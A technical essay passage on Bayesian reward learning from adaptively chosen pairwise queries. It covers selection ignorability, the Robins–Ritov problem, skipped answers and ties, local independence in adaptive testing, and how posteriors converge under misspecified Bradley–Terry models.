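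The assumption about shares is the weak point, because greedy rules violate it. In a simulation with 15 essays and 450 comparisons, a rule that picked the pair with the most uncertain outcome covered only 49% of the 105 possible pairs, and a rule designed to spread the scores apart covered 66%. Picking a pair at random some constant fraction of the time fixes this, because every pair then eventually gets its minimum share. With one comparison in five chosen at random, coverage rose to 72% and 81% respectively. It did not reach 100% because about 90 random picks cannot cover 105 pairs.

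The purely greedy rules ended with rankings as accurate as those of the rules that mixed in random comparisons, or slightly better. This is unsurprising, because the condition is stronger than the learner needs. Two essays can be placed relative to each other through a third, so a chain of just 14 pairs, each compared again and again, would be enough to fix all 15 scores. The theorem relies on random comparisons because it covers every adaptive rule, including bad ones. A learner that always maximises information gain about the scores converges without random queries if the scores lie in a bounded range, because a Bradley–Terry model of finitely many essays then satisfies Kujala's conditions. This result again sets aside true scores of prior probability zero.

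### A wrong prior that more data corrects

All of this assumes that the prior describes the people the learner meets. The learner that stops at the first yes is miscalibrated if its 600 people lean towards no, with the density of θ falling linearly from 2 at θ = 0 to 0 at θ = 1. Those who say yes at once then have an average θ of 1/2, but the learner still reports 2/3. It also gives a probability of 3/4 that such a person's θ is above 1/2, which is true of only half of them.

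The mistake shrinks as answers accumulate. A uniform prior has about the weight of two imaginary answers, one yes and one no, which matters a great deal after two real answers and hardly at all after two hundred. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2014), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, note that the prior's influence generally shrinks this way in smooth models with few parameters. In large samples, all Bayesians whose priors have a continuous, positive density agree with one another and with the best frequentist methods. They then describe several problems with very many parameters, including one about selection, in which the prior's influence never becomes negligible.

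### The Robins–Ritov problem

James Robins and Yaacov Ritov published the example in 1997. In terms of queries, the aim is to find the share of queries in an enormous bank to which a person would say yes. The software draws queries from the bank at random. It asks the person each one with some probability g and otherwise skips it, where g differs from query to query and the analyst knows it for every query.

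In Ritov and colleagues' construction, g is 3/4 for half of the queries and 1/4 for the other half. The two kinds are mixed so finely that a query's content doesn't help predict its kind. One person says yes to any query with probability 5/8. Another says yes with probability 3/4 to the queries the software is more likely to draw and 1/4 to the others. The table gives the expected counts when the software draws 1,600 queries.

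| | Same probability throughout | Probability equal to g |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured queries: asked, yes | 600, 375 | 600, 450 |
| Other queries: asked, yes | 200, 125 | 200, 50 |
| Share of yes among the queries asked | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Share of yes over the whole bank | 5/8 | 1/2 |

Each person says yes to 500 of 800 questions, so we can't tell them apart without g. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate, standard in survey statistics, weights each yes by 1/g, because a query with a one-in-four chance of selection stands for four queries in the bank. The estimate is (375 × 4/3 + 125 × 4)/1,600 = 5/8 for the person on the left and (450 × 4/3 + 50 × 4)/1,600 = 1/2 for the person on the right.

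Suppose a Bayesian's prior for the person's answers does not depend on g. The selection terms then cancel from the posterior, as in the proof of ignorability, so the Bayesian reaches the same conclusions as someone who never learned g. Ritov and colleagues show that no method can estimate the share consistently without g unless g or the answer probabilities vary smoothly across the bank. Without such smoothness, the Bayesian's estimate is therefore inconsistent too, even though the posterior is calculated correctly.

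Ritov and colleagues imagine a university that surveys its students, using everything in its files to choose whom to sample, and a statistician who wants to know only how many students are firstborn. If the statistician later learns each student's chance of selection, g, there is no obvious reason to change any belief about who is firstborn, so the prior looks harmless. If the answers vary smoothly, the Bayesian who ignores g does better than the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

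A Bayesian can fix the estimate by making the prior depend on g, with the expected answer to each query tied to 1/g. The posterior then reproduces the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, up to an error that shrinks as the sample grows. But the same posterior gives inconsistent estimates of other quantities, such as the average answer to the queries that the software asks with more than a certain probability.

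Ritov and colleagues also prove that if a uniformly good estimator exists, the Bayesian's posterior converges just as fast for a set of parameter values with prior probability 1. This doesn't contradict the example, because a Bayesian with such a prior considers it practically impossible for a person's answers to track g across thousands of unrelated queries, and the dispute is about whether anyone believes that.

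### Prior independence as a claim about selection bias

Linero argues that few people do. Selection bias here is the average answer to the queries asked minus the average over the bank. It equals the covariance between the probability of a yes and the probability of selection, divided by the average probability of selection. For the person on the right of the table, it is (1/16)/(1/2) = 1/8, the difference between 5/8 and 1/2.

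When the answers and the selection each depend on many parameters, the independent priors of premise 3 assume that there is hardly any selection bias, even if the Bayesian who chose them meant to be neutral about it. The bias depends on the correlation between the two sets of parameters, and two independent random directions in P dimensions are almost certainly close to perpendicular. Their typical correlation is about 1/√P, which is 0.32 for ten dimensions and 0.03 for a thousand. Linero shows that in a linear model with independent normal priors, the selection bias has a normal prior centred on zero with a variance proportional to 1/P. Measuring more covariates therefore strengthens the assumption, although the definition of the bias doesn't involve them.

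Linero used simulations with 200 subjects and 1,000 covariates to test whether data overcome this. Two analyses estimated the effect of an exposure on an outcome when the covariates could influence both. One used independent priors. The other centred the prior for the outcome coefficients on a multiple of the estimated exposure coefficients, with the multiple determined by the data.

| Selection bias in the simulated data | Coverage of 95% intervals: independent, linked priors | Typical error: independent, linked priors |
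|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 95% | 0.08, 0.11 |
| Moderate | 12%, 95% | 0.25, 0.11 |
| Strong | 0%, 96% | 0.96, 0.11 |

The independent priors do better only when their hidden assumption is true, and even then only slightly. Linero concludes that Bayesians should reject prior independence by default in such problems.

When covariates are strongly related, their number overstates the problem. If 1,000 covariates mostly reflect five underlying factors, the prior for selection bias has a spread of order 1/√5 rather than 1/√1,000. In Linero's simulations, the independent priors did much better under such conditions, but priors that allowed for selection bias still outperformed them.

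### When the learner knows its own selection rule

A learner that runs its own software has no unknown selection parameters, so premise 3 holds automatically. That does not settle the objection, because the analyst in the Robins–Ritov problem also knows g. When a prior spreads its probability over a vast number of possible reward functions, almost all of them are nearly uncorrelated with any given function, including a known one such as g.

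Linero shows this for Gaussian processes, which some designers use to represent rewards. Under a common prior, the variance of the selection bias can shrink exponentially in the number of covariates, whatever the known selection probabilities are. In simulations where the analyst knew those probabilities, a Gaussian process that ignored them performed well with 5 covariates but poorly with 20. Adding the selection probability as an input to the model fixed the problem.

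In an example with known stopping times, Ritov and colleagues took a picture with 110,100 pixels as the unknown quantity and used the grey levels of an unrelated picture to decide how many noisy measurements to take of each pixel. A Bayesian with independent normal priors estimated the sum of the pixel values with an error of 0.05, against 0.009 for simple averages. When every pixel had the same number of measurements, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.0071 and 0.0072. The Bayesian estimate pulls each pixel towards the overall mean, and pulls harder where there are fewer measurements. The resulting errors cancel in the sum if the number of measurements is unrelated to brightness. Here they did not cancel, because the two pictures happened to be correlated.

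For a query learner, how much this matters depends mostly on the reward model. The coffee task has only four weights, so a few dozen good answers can outweigh the prior, and each answer is informative about all the queries not yet asked. A neural network or Gaussian process with many inputs is much closer to Linero's setting, particularly if the target queries range far beyond those the learner asked. The source of the selection rule also matters. If a rule uses only the log, its choices can be related to the person's reward only through recorded answers, which are already in the likelihood, or by accident, as with the two pictures. Linero's simulations instead use selection probabilities that are fixed before any answer comes in and deliberately related to the outcome, so they are only indirect evidence about adaptive rules.

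A worried designer can record the probability with which the software chose each query and give it to the reward model as an extra input. This works only if the software chooses queries partly at random. If it always chooses the most informative query, every other query has probability zero at that step, so the extra input cannot distinguish between the unasked queries, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimator would require dividing by zero.

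## Selection that carries unrecorded information

Premise 1 fails when something outside the log influences the choice of queries, such as an answer that an engineer later deletes. Premise 2 fails when an answer depends on earlier queries and answers as well as the current query. Both can fail even when the Bradley–Terry formula gives the right probability for any query asked on its own. Some cases below, such as skipped queries and the order of the options on the screen, also change the probabilities for a single query.

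Much of the evidence comes from educational testing. The simplest model, the Rasch model, sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a student and a question in place of two options. Adaptive tests give harder questions to students who have been answering correctly, much as a reward learner picks its next query based on earlier answers.

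### Deleted answers and screened questions

Suppose the coffee-task learner starts with an even trade-off as a warm-up. The person picks A, so the learner presents a second even trade-off, and the person picks B. The team deletes the warm-up answer. The learner calculates probabilities of 0.075 for laptop-only, 0.551 for person-only and 0.375 for mixed from the one remaining answer. With both answers, the probabilities are 0.233, 0.233 and 0.534.

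The missing term is the probability that the learner would ask the second question, summed over the possible warm-up answers:

P(q₂ | w) = Σ P(q₂ | q₁, y₁) × P(y₁ | q₁, w)

The learner asks a second even trade-off only after answer A, so the selection term equals the probability of A, which is 0.881, 0.119 and 0.401 for the three candidates. Including this term restores the complete posterior. Without it, the posterior gives too little probability to the rewards that the deleted answers favored. The simplest repair is to keep the answers. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn (2024), in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, state that selection in adaptive tests is ignorable only if all the answers that determined it stay in the analysis.

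Screening by someone who knows the person has a similar effect. Suppose a designer drafts two even trade-offs and shows them to the person's partner, who strikes out each obvious question with probability 0.8 and never strikes out a close one. For someone who cares about only one feature, both questions are obvious, and both survive with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. For someone with mixed weights, both are close and always survive. If the person answers A and B, a learner that ignores the screening gives the mixed weights a probability of 0.534, but the correct figure is 0.966. The learner gives too much probability to people for whom the partner would probably have struck out these questions. A partner who kept only the obvious questions would cause the opposite error.

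Neither deletion nor screening changes how the person answers. Each logged answer still has the probability that the noise model gives it, so the learner has less evidence, but what it has is sound. Further answers gradually make up for what is missing.

Ignoring how questions were chosen can bias estimates when an analyst pools many people who each answer only a few questions. Jewsbury and colleagues simulated 60,000 students in groups of low, medium and high ability, and used outside information to give each group questions of matching difficulty. They then estimated each question's discrimination, which plays the same role as β because it measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. When the analysis ignored the groups, it underestimated the discrimination of the targeted questions by 0.15 to 0.20 on average. Including the group as a variable cut the average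 error to 0.03 or less.

The same repair, adding the group as a variable, biases the estimates when the recorded answers determined the groups. In a simulated adaptive test, it inflated the estimated discrimination of the targeted questions by 0.67 to 0.81, because the analysis then counted the students' early answers twice. Some real tests mix the two kinds of selection. An international survey of adult skills, for example, chooses questions by earlier answers as well as by education level and native-speaker status. Jewsbury and colleagues advise analysts to include those two background variables and ignore the adaptive routing. For a query learner, this means recording what the screener knew, or at least which drafts the screener rejected, and leaving the learner's own choices out of the model.

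### Skipped questions

Skipping is worse because the person's reaction to a question can determine whether the answer reaches the log. Suppose the person's choices follow the Gumbel-noise derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula, except that the person skips whenever the two noisy totals are within 1 of each other. If d is the true difference R(A) − R(B), with β equal to 1, then

P(picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − d))

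P(picks B) = 1 / (1 + exp(1 + d))

and the person skips the rest of the time. A skipped question should contribute P(skip | q, w) to the likelihood, and an answered one should contribute the probability above in place of the usual Bradley–Terry probability.

The learner asks four even trade-offs. The person picks B once and skips the other three, and the software drops the skips.

| Candidate | Picks A | Picks B | Skips | Posterior, skips dropped | Posterior, skips counted |
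|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop-only | 0.731 | 0.047 | 0.222 | 0.075 | 0.013 |
| Person-only | 0.047 | 0.731 | 0.222 | 0.551 | 0.197 |
| Mixed | 0.198 | 0.354 | 0.448 | 0.375 | 0.790 |

Three skips are strong evidence that the person finds these choices close, and the choices are close only under the mixed weights. A learner that sees just the one answer instead infers that the person probably cares only about distance from people.

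Collecting more answers does not fix this. If the true difference is 1, the person would pick A 73% of the time if forced to choose. Among the questions they don't skip, they pick A 81% of the time, and a learner that treats this as the true rate estimates the difference as 1.43. The person appears more decisive than they are, so the learner becomes overconfident about other choices too. Adaptive learners are especially prone to this error because expected information gain favors questions whose answers are hard to predict, including many of the close calls that people skip.

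In psychometrics, Lord (1973) argued in *Estimation of Latent Ability and Item Parameters When There Are Omitted Responses* that analysts cannot properly treat omitted questions as wrong answers, and proposed a way to use the information in the omissions. *Response Time-Based Treatment of Omitted Responses* warns of the opposite error, overestimating ability when students skip questions partly because they cannot answer them.

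Modelling the skips helps only modestly. In the simulations in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, a model of skipping gave unbiased estimates under only one of the simulated mechanisms, and ignoring the skips was only slightly more biased. However, the model did detect under every condition that the skips were not ignorable.

Reward learners face the same choice when people can declare a tie. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), which studies rankings of chatbots by human votes, describes dropping all ties before fitting a Bradley–Terry model as one option. If people call a tie when the options feel close, dropping ties produces the inflation calculated above. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) adds ties to the Bradley–Terry model and analyses how leaving them out biases the measured strength of preferences, but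 it has no real human data that includes ties. A designer can offer a "too close to call" button, log each use with the question, and estimate the person's threshold for using it along with the weights.

### Does adaptive testing violate local independence?

Test theorists call their version of premise 2 local independence, meaning that a student's answers are independent given the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions. They have disagreed about whether adaptive tests violate it. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (Wang, Berger and Burdick, 2013) gives adaptive testing as an example of a violation, because each question depends on earlier answers. James Berger, the second author, also defended the likelihood principle with Wolpert.

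*Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?* (Mislevy and Chang, 1998) traces the problem to a definition written for fixed tests. A small design from *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models* (van Rijn, Ali and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem. Every student answers question 1, then gets an easy question if they answered wrong or a hard one if they answered right.

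Suppose a student has a 60% chance of getting question 1 right and an 80% chance of getting an easier question right. On a fixed test of these two questions, the probability of a wrong answer followed by a right one is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. An adaptive test gives the easier question only after a wrong answer to question 1, so once we know the student was given these two questions, the probability of that pattern is 0.8, and the usual formula seems to fail.

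Mislevy and Chang resolve the paradox by adding notation for the selection mechanism. The student gets question 1 wrong with probability 0.4, the software then picks the easy question with probability 1, and the student answers that question correctly with probability 0.8. The product, 0.32, is the correct probability of the whole record, including the choice of question. The student's chance of getting the easy question right is 0.8 regardless of the first answer, so premise 2 holds. The answers are dependent only if one treats the list of questions as fixed in advance, and Wang and colleagues' remark about adaptive testing is correct only in that sense.

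Mislevy and Wu's *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (1996) considers the related issue of whether the unasked questions are ignorable. According to van Rijn and colleagues, the paper proved that the missing answers in an adaptive test are missing at random, which is Rubin's condition on outcomes. They are not missing completely at random, because the recorded answers influence which ones are missing. Bayesian inference with independent priors does not need that stricter condition, but methods that compare a statistic with its distribution over repeated tests do.

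One common way to check premise 2 against data is to compare how often students give each pair of answers with how often the model predicts that pair. Van Rijn and colleagues show that on adaptive data this check goes wrong unless the predictions account for the routing. In the small design, nobody gets question 1 right and then answers the easy question, and if the check ignored the routing, that gap would look like evidence against independence. A query designer can therefore leave the selection rule out of the posterior but must include it when testing the model.

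Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, support Mislevy's side. They prove that under the Rasch model, a test that always matches the next question to the current estimate of ability gives a consistent estimate. They also construct an adaptive test whose questions get more discriminating without limit. In that test, an unlucky run of early answers can leave the estimate too low forever, even if every later answer is right. The answers are independent given ability, so the failure comes entirely from the choice of questions.

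### Answers that depend on earlier answers

Answers can also depend on one another even given the queries and w. The learner then wrongly uses P(yₖ | qₖ, w) in place of P(yₖ | qₖ, hₖ, w).

Wang and colleagues studied a reading program in a Mississippi school district that removes words from an article and has the student choose a replacement for each from four options. A student who misunderstands an article may get many of its questions wrong, and one who is ill or upset may do badly all day. The researchers added a random effect for each article and each day, and found generally strong evidence of both kinds of dependence. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) found a pair of questions in an astronomy test in which the second builds on the first, so getting the first right raised the chance of getting the second right at any level of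 ability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs among the Bradley–Terry assumptions in training language models, and notes that the data often violate these assumptions.

Suppose a person in the coffee task likes to be consistent. When a trade-off looks familiar, they repeat their last answer half the time and otherwise consider it afresh. The learner asks about three even trade-offs in a row, because after each A another even trade-off maximises expected information gain, and the person picks A every time. Treating the answers as independent, the learner reports a probability of 0.91 for the laptop-only weights. The correct figure is 0.77, because the second and third answers may just repeat the one before. Van Rijn and colleagues note that dependence between answers can also inflate the apparent precision of a test score.

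Fatigue lowers β as the session goes on. An answer of A to an even trade-off favors laptop-only over person-only by a factor of 7.4 when β is 1, but only 2.7 when β is 0.5. A learner that assumes a constant β therefore gives late answers too much weight.

People can also change their minds as they learn about the options. A posterior that assumes fixed weights then narrows around a mixture of old and new preferences. In a model of student testing, Wang and colleagues let each student's ability drift from day to day. For 25 students, their running estimates had a mean squared error of 0.085, compared with 0.131 for the testing company's method, which relied heavily on a student's past results. The true abilities were unknown, so they measured error against their model's own retrospective estimates, which somewhat favors their model.

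The order of the options on the screen can also matter. Suppose that being shown first adds 1 to an option's log-odds. If the software always shows A first, the posterior errs towards rewards that favor A. Randomising the order removes this bias but makes people look less consistent than they are, so a true log-odds difference of 1 looks like 0.80. It is better to randomise the order, record it, and estimate the size of the effect. The log should also contain the time and position of each question, so that the noise model can include a β that changes over the session and an effect shared by similar questions.

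### People who guess the purpose of a question

A person may also respond to the selection rule itself. Suppose someone picks A on an even trade-off, sees a second one, and takes it as a hint that the first answer was wrong. In 30% of the cases where they would have picked A again, they switch to B. For the record A then B, the correct posterior is 0.459 for laptop-only, 0.149 for person-only and 0.392 for mixed. A learner that ignores the effect still computes 0.233, 0.233 and 0.534, because it treats switches caused by the hint as evidence of mixed preferences.

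The selection rule no longer cancels here, because it appears in the probability of the answer. If the person knew that the questions came from a fixed list, they would have no reason to switch, and the same two answers would support a different posterior. Other people may exaggerate to make sure the robot learns what they want. Telling people how the software picks its questions, and that a repeated question is not a correction, removes some of the problem. Handling the rest requires a noise model that includes the person's beliefs about the learner. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) cites several such models, including ones for people who deliberately teach the robot or act strategically.

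### Options the person never compared

Freedman and colleagues study a learner that is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper packet, which contains more peanuts, infers that the shopper likes flashy wrappers and higher prices. The denominator of the robot's Boltzmann-rational formula sums over the wrong set of options.

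They tested this in four simulated grid worlds, where a robot has to learn how much a person dislikes lava and delay. The simulated person demonstrated the best route from one set, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from another set. The table gives the results for five kinds of mismatch. Regret is the true reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so a negative value means the mistake helped.

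| Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Best option open to the person? | Robot's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, all inside it | Yes | Usually too high | 0.04 |
| Larger, containing it | Yes | Usually too low | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| Larger, containing it | No | Usually too low | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

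The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two sets turns one mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely in either order. Few real mistakes are likely to be this symmetric.

The last row is by far the worst, with a regret of 24.7 in one case. The person picks the better of two bad routes, but the robot's assumed set contains only better routes than these. The person's choice then looks like the worst available, and the robot infers that they want more lava and a longer journey. But the median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, so most mistakes were too small to change the robot's route.

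Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set when in doubt, since this makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely, though it causes some underconfidence. Their experiments used randomly generated sets and simulated people, so they provide little evidence about how often each kind of mismatch occurs in practice.

The problem can arise even with pairwise queries. The software has a record of which two routes it displayed, but not of whether the person watched both to the end, or rejected one because it was worse than the route they normally take. It can log which options the person opened, and when an answer looks very unlikely under every candidate reward, it can prompt the person to say what they were comparing.

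## The best-fitting reward under a wrong noise model

When the noise model is wrong, the selection terms still cancel, so two learners with different selection rules compute the same posterior from the same record. Usually, though, their rules produce different records. If the noise model is correct, this difference matters less as answers accumulate, because any sufficiently varied set of queries leads to the true reward. Under a wrong noise model, the posterior concentrates on the reward that best fits the answers to the queries the learner asked, so different queries can lead to different rewards however many answers the learner collects.

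### Where the posterior ends up

Suppose a person picks option A with probability 0.5, but the learner's model allows only the values 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) uses this example to show that the posterior still converges, in this case to 0.6.

The measure of closeness that decides this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one query q, let P*(y | q) be the true probability of answer y and P(y | q, w) the probability that the noise model gives it under weights w. The divergence is

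KL(q, w) = Σ P*(y | q) × log [P*(y | q) / P(y | q, w)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In the example, the divergence is 0.020 nats for 0.6 and 0.087 nats for 0.3, the next best value.

With many different queries, let f(q) be the share of q among the queries asked. The best-fitting reward is the one whose weights minimise

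D(w) = Σ f(q) × KL(q, w)

The reason is a law of large numbers. The log of the likelihood ratio between two candidates is a sum with one term per answer, and the average term settles down to the difference between their values of D. After N answers, therefore,

posterior(w) / posterior(w′) ≈ [prior(w) / prior(w′)] × exp(−N × [D(w) − D(w′)])

If w′ fits better than w by only 0.01 nats per answer, a thousand answers favor it by a factor of about 22,000.

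Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the original result for models with a limited number of parameters. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended it to much more flexible models, which matters for designers who represent rewards with Gaussian processes or neural networks. In both cases, the posterior can only give probability to candidates that already have some under the prior.

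Berk also gave an example in which the posterior never settles. If the model allows only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of picking A, and the person picks A half the time, the two candidates fit equally badly. Each A multiplies the odds in favor of 0.75 by three and each B divides them by three, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift. After 10,000 answers, the numbers of As and Bs typically differ by about 100, which makes the learner all but certain of one candidate. With enough further answers it will become equally certain of the other, and it will keep switching forever. This confidence is spurious. Kleijn and van der Vaart show more generally, in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, that the width of a posterior is not a valid guide to error when the model is wrong.

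Berk's theorem assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution, but an adaptive learner's observations don't meet that assumption. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) drops it and allows any rule that picks the next action from a finite set based on the current posterior. After many answers, the posterior puts almost all its probability on candidates whose D, calculated from the shares of queries asked so far, is close to the lowest possible. This holds even if the shares never converge. So predicting what an adaptive learner will believe requires knowing how often it asked each query, but not the order or the reasons.

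### Three options that no scores can fit

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) derive the same formula for the Bradley–Terry model. They start from the way developers usually fit reward models, which is to maximise the likelihood of the observed choices. They prove that this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

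They also show exactly when the weights do not matter. A set of choice probabilities fits the Bradley–Terry model if and only if there is a positive number h for each option such that

P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) = h(A) / h(B)

for every pair that the data contain. If so, the fit recovers the true probability for every such pair, whatever the weights. One way to guarantee this is to produce the preferred and rejected responses separately, for example from a "good" generator and a "bad" one. The score of a response is then the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the two generators produce it. People who compare two given responses offer no such guarantee.

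After taking logarithms, the condition requires the log-odds of A over C to equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C. A person might prefer A to B and B to C, each with log-odds of 1, but find A and C so different that the choice between them is difficult, with log-odds of only 0.5. This person picks the better option 73% of the time when comparing A with B or B with C, and 62% of the time when comparing A with C.

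No scores can reproduce this, because the gaps of 1 between A and B and 1 between B and C would have to add up to 0.5. The best-fitting scores always make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If the learner asks about the three pairs equally often, A wins 0.731 + 0.622, or about 1.35, times per round of three queries. Fitted gaps of 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 1 between A and C predict 0.622 + 0.731, the same total. The fit gets every pair wrong, but the errors cancel in each option's total.

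If the learner asks only about neighbouring pairs, the person compares A only with B and chooses A 73% of the time, so the learner fits a reward gap of 1 between them. The fitted gap between B and C is also 1, which makes the gap between A and C 2. The learner then predicts that the person will choose A over C with probability 0.88, when the true probability is 0.62.

If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, it would be sound to ask only about neighbours, since a chain of comparisons fixes all the scores. Here the learner has no data comparing A with C, so its prediction for that pair rests entirely on the rule of addition, which is false.

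### A rule that prefers close calls

One selection rule that Jayasinghe and colleagues simulated picks the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict under the current fit. Suppose the learner has already asked about each of the three pairs 100 times and now adopts this rule. The fitted gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is always the largest. A and C are therefore always the most predictable pair under the fit, and the learner never asks about them again. The table shows the fit as the record grows, assuming the answers come in exactly their true proportions.

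| Queries so far (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Fitted gaps (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Predicted probability of A over C (true value 0.62) |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 0.50, 0.50, 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 250, 250, 100 | 0.67, 0.67, 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 700, 700, 100 | 0.84, 0.84, 1.69 | 0.84 |
| 6,100, 6,100, 100 | 0.98, 0.98, 1.96 | 0.88 |

The choice between A and C is actually this person's closest call, but the learner never asks about it, even though its rule is meant to select close calls. Each new answer about a neighbouring pair also widens the fitted gap between A and C, which makes the rule even further from selecting that pair.

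A designer who monitors the model's accuracy on the queries the learner asks would see steady improvement. By the last row, the model predicts the answers for both neighbouring pairs almost perfectly. If the three pairs matter equally in use, the average divergence from the true probabilities is 0.027 nats for the fit with equal weights but 0.073 nats for the fit to neighbouring pairs alone. The difference, 0.046 nats, is the active learning bias.

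Asking one question in ten at random reduces the error but does not remove it. About 3% of queries then compare A and C, and the fitted gaps settle at 0.92, 0.92 and 1.84, with a predicted probability of 0.86.

The review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains that Bayesian methods for choosing data are especially sensitive to a wrong model because they use the model both to fit the data and to decide which data to gather.

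The same review notes that the data are still usable with a correct model. In the example, an analyst could estimate each pair's probability separately and get all three right on average. But only 100 of the 12,300 answers in the last row concern A and C, so the estimate for that pair would have a standard error of about 0.05.

### When the fit picks the queries and the queries fix the fit

Economists have studied this circularity for decades, mostly in firms and workers rather than robots. In a standard example that goes back to Nyarko (1991), a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but it considers only intercepts between 33 and 40 and slopes between 3 and 3.5, so it rules out the true line,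 which has an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4.

If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting line has an intercept of 40 and a slope of 3. That line predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so the monopolist raises its price. If it always charges 10, the best-fitting lines predict revenue of at least 53 at a price of 2, so it cuts its price. The monopolist therefore cannot settle on either price.

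Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, defined the point at which such a process can come to rest. In terms of queries, a Berk–Nash equilibrium consists of a set of query shares and a belief about the reward that satisfy two conditions:

- Every query with a positive share is one that the selection rule would choose under the belief.
- The belief gives probability only to rewards that fit best, given those query shares.

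In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges the high price one time in 36. The best-fitting line then has an intercept of 40 and a slope of 10/3, and both prices appear to earn the same revenue, 66.7.

For the rule that prefers close calls, asking equally often about A–B and B–C and never about A–C is an equilibrium. The best-fitting gaps are 1, 1 and 2, and under those gaps the two neighbouring pairs are the closest calls. In other equilibria, the learner asks about a single pair forever. For example, it may ask only about A and B and correctly estimate a gap of 1, but believe from a few unlucky early answers that the gap between B and C is 1.3. Because A–B then looks like the closer call, the learner never asks about B and C and never corrects its estimate. This kind of error can also happen with a correct noise model, and occasional random queries correct it, but they do not correct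 the errors that come from the wrong model. Esponda and Pouzo stress that under a wrong model, beliefs can be false and depend on the learner's actions even if it never stops experimenting.

An equilibrium is a possible resting point, but a learner need not reach one. If a learner's actions converge, they converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as Esponda and Pouzo show under certain conditions. Several things can happen otherwise:

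- **The actions alternate but their shares converge.** In an example from Esponda and colleagues, one action succeeds with probability 3/4 and another with probability 1/4, but the learner believes that both have the same success rate. It prefers the first action when it thinks success unlikely and the second when it thinks success likely. Each action produces evidence in favor of the other, and the learner ends up taking each half the time, with an estimated success rate of 1/2.
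- **The shares themselves cycle forever.** Another of their examples has three actions, and the data from each push the learner towards the next. Equal shares are the only equilibrium, but any small departure from them grows, and the probability of converging to them is zero.

They prove that a learner with a single unknown parameter cannot cycle in this way. If one parameter value always fits best and there are finitely many equilibrium values, the belief converges to one of those values. This guarantee does not extend to rewards with several weights.

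When there are several equilibria, the starting point can determine which one learning reaches. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) considers equilibria in which one action is the only optimal choice under every best-fitting belief. It proves that, for some initial beliefs, each of these equilibria is the long-run outcome with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Two designers who use the same software with different priors, or different warm-up questions, could therefore infer different rewards for the same person, and more data would not remove the difference.

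### Learners that seek information

The economic models mostly describe agents who want high payoffs, while a query learner typically wants information. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) comes closest to the query learner's case, because its agent may give up payoff now to learn.

Their agent is a seller with three possible prices, labelled −1, 0 and 1, who believes that one of two demand curves, H or L, is correct. H predicts a profit of 1 at price 1 and −3 at price −1, and L predicts the reverse. Both predict a profit of 0 at price 0, so the seller learns nothing by charging it. The true profits are −1.3 at either extreme price and −0.3 at price 0. At price 1, the true profit is closer to L's prediction of −3 than to H's prediction of 1, so a seller who charges 1 because it believes in H gathers evidence for L. Likewise, a seller who charges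 −1 because it believes in L gathers evidence for H.

A seller who cares only about current profit eventually becomes unsure enough to choose price 0, and stays there. A sufficiently patient seller expects to gain a lot from learning which curve is correct, so it never chooses price 0 and instead swings between the extreme prices forever. In this example, patience permanently costs the seller 1 unit of profit per period. If one of the two curves had been correct, a sufficiently patient seller would have found the best price.

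Although real sellers might notice the swings and start to doubt their model, Fudenberg and colleagues argue that a Bayesian has no reason to reject it, because every sequence of profits has positive probability under the model. A designer who wants to catch the error must therefore add a separate test.

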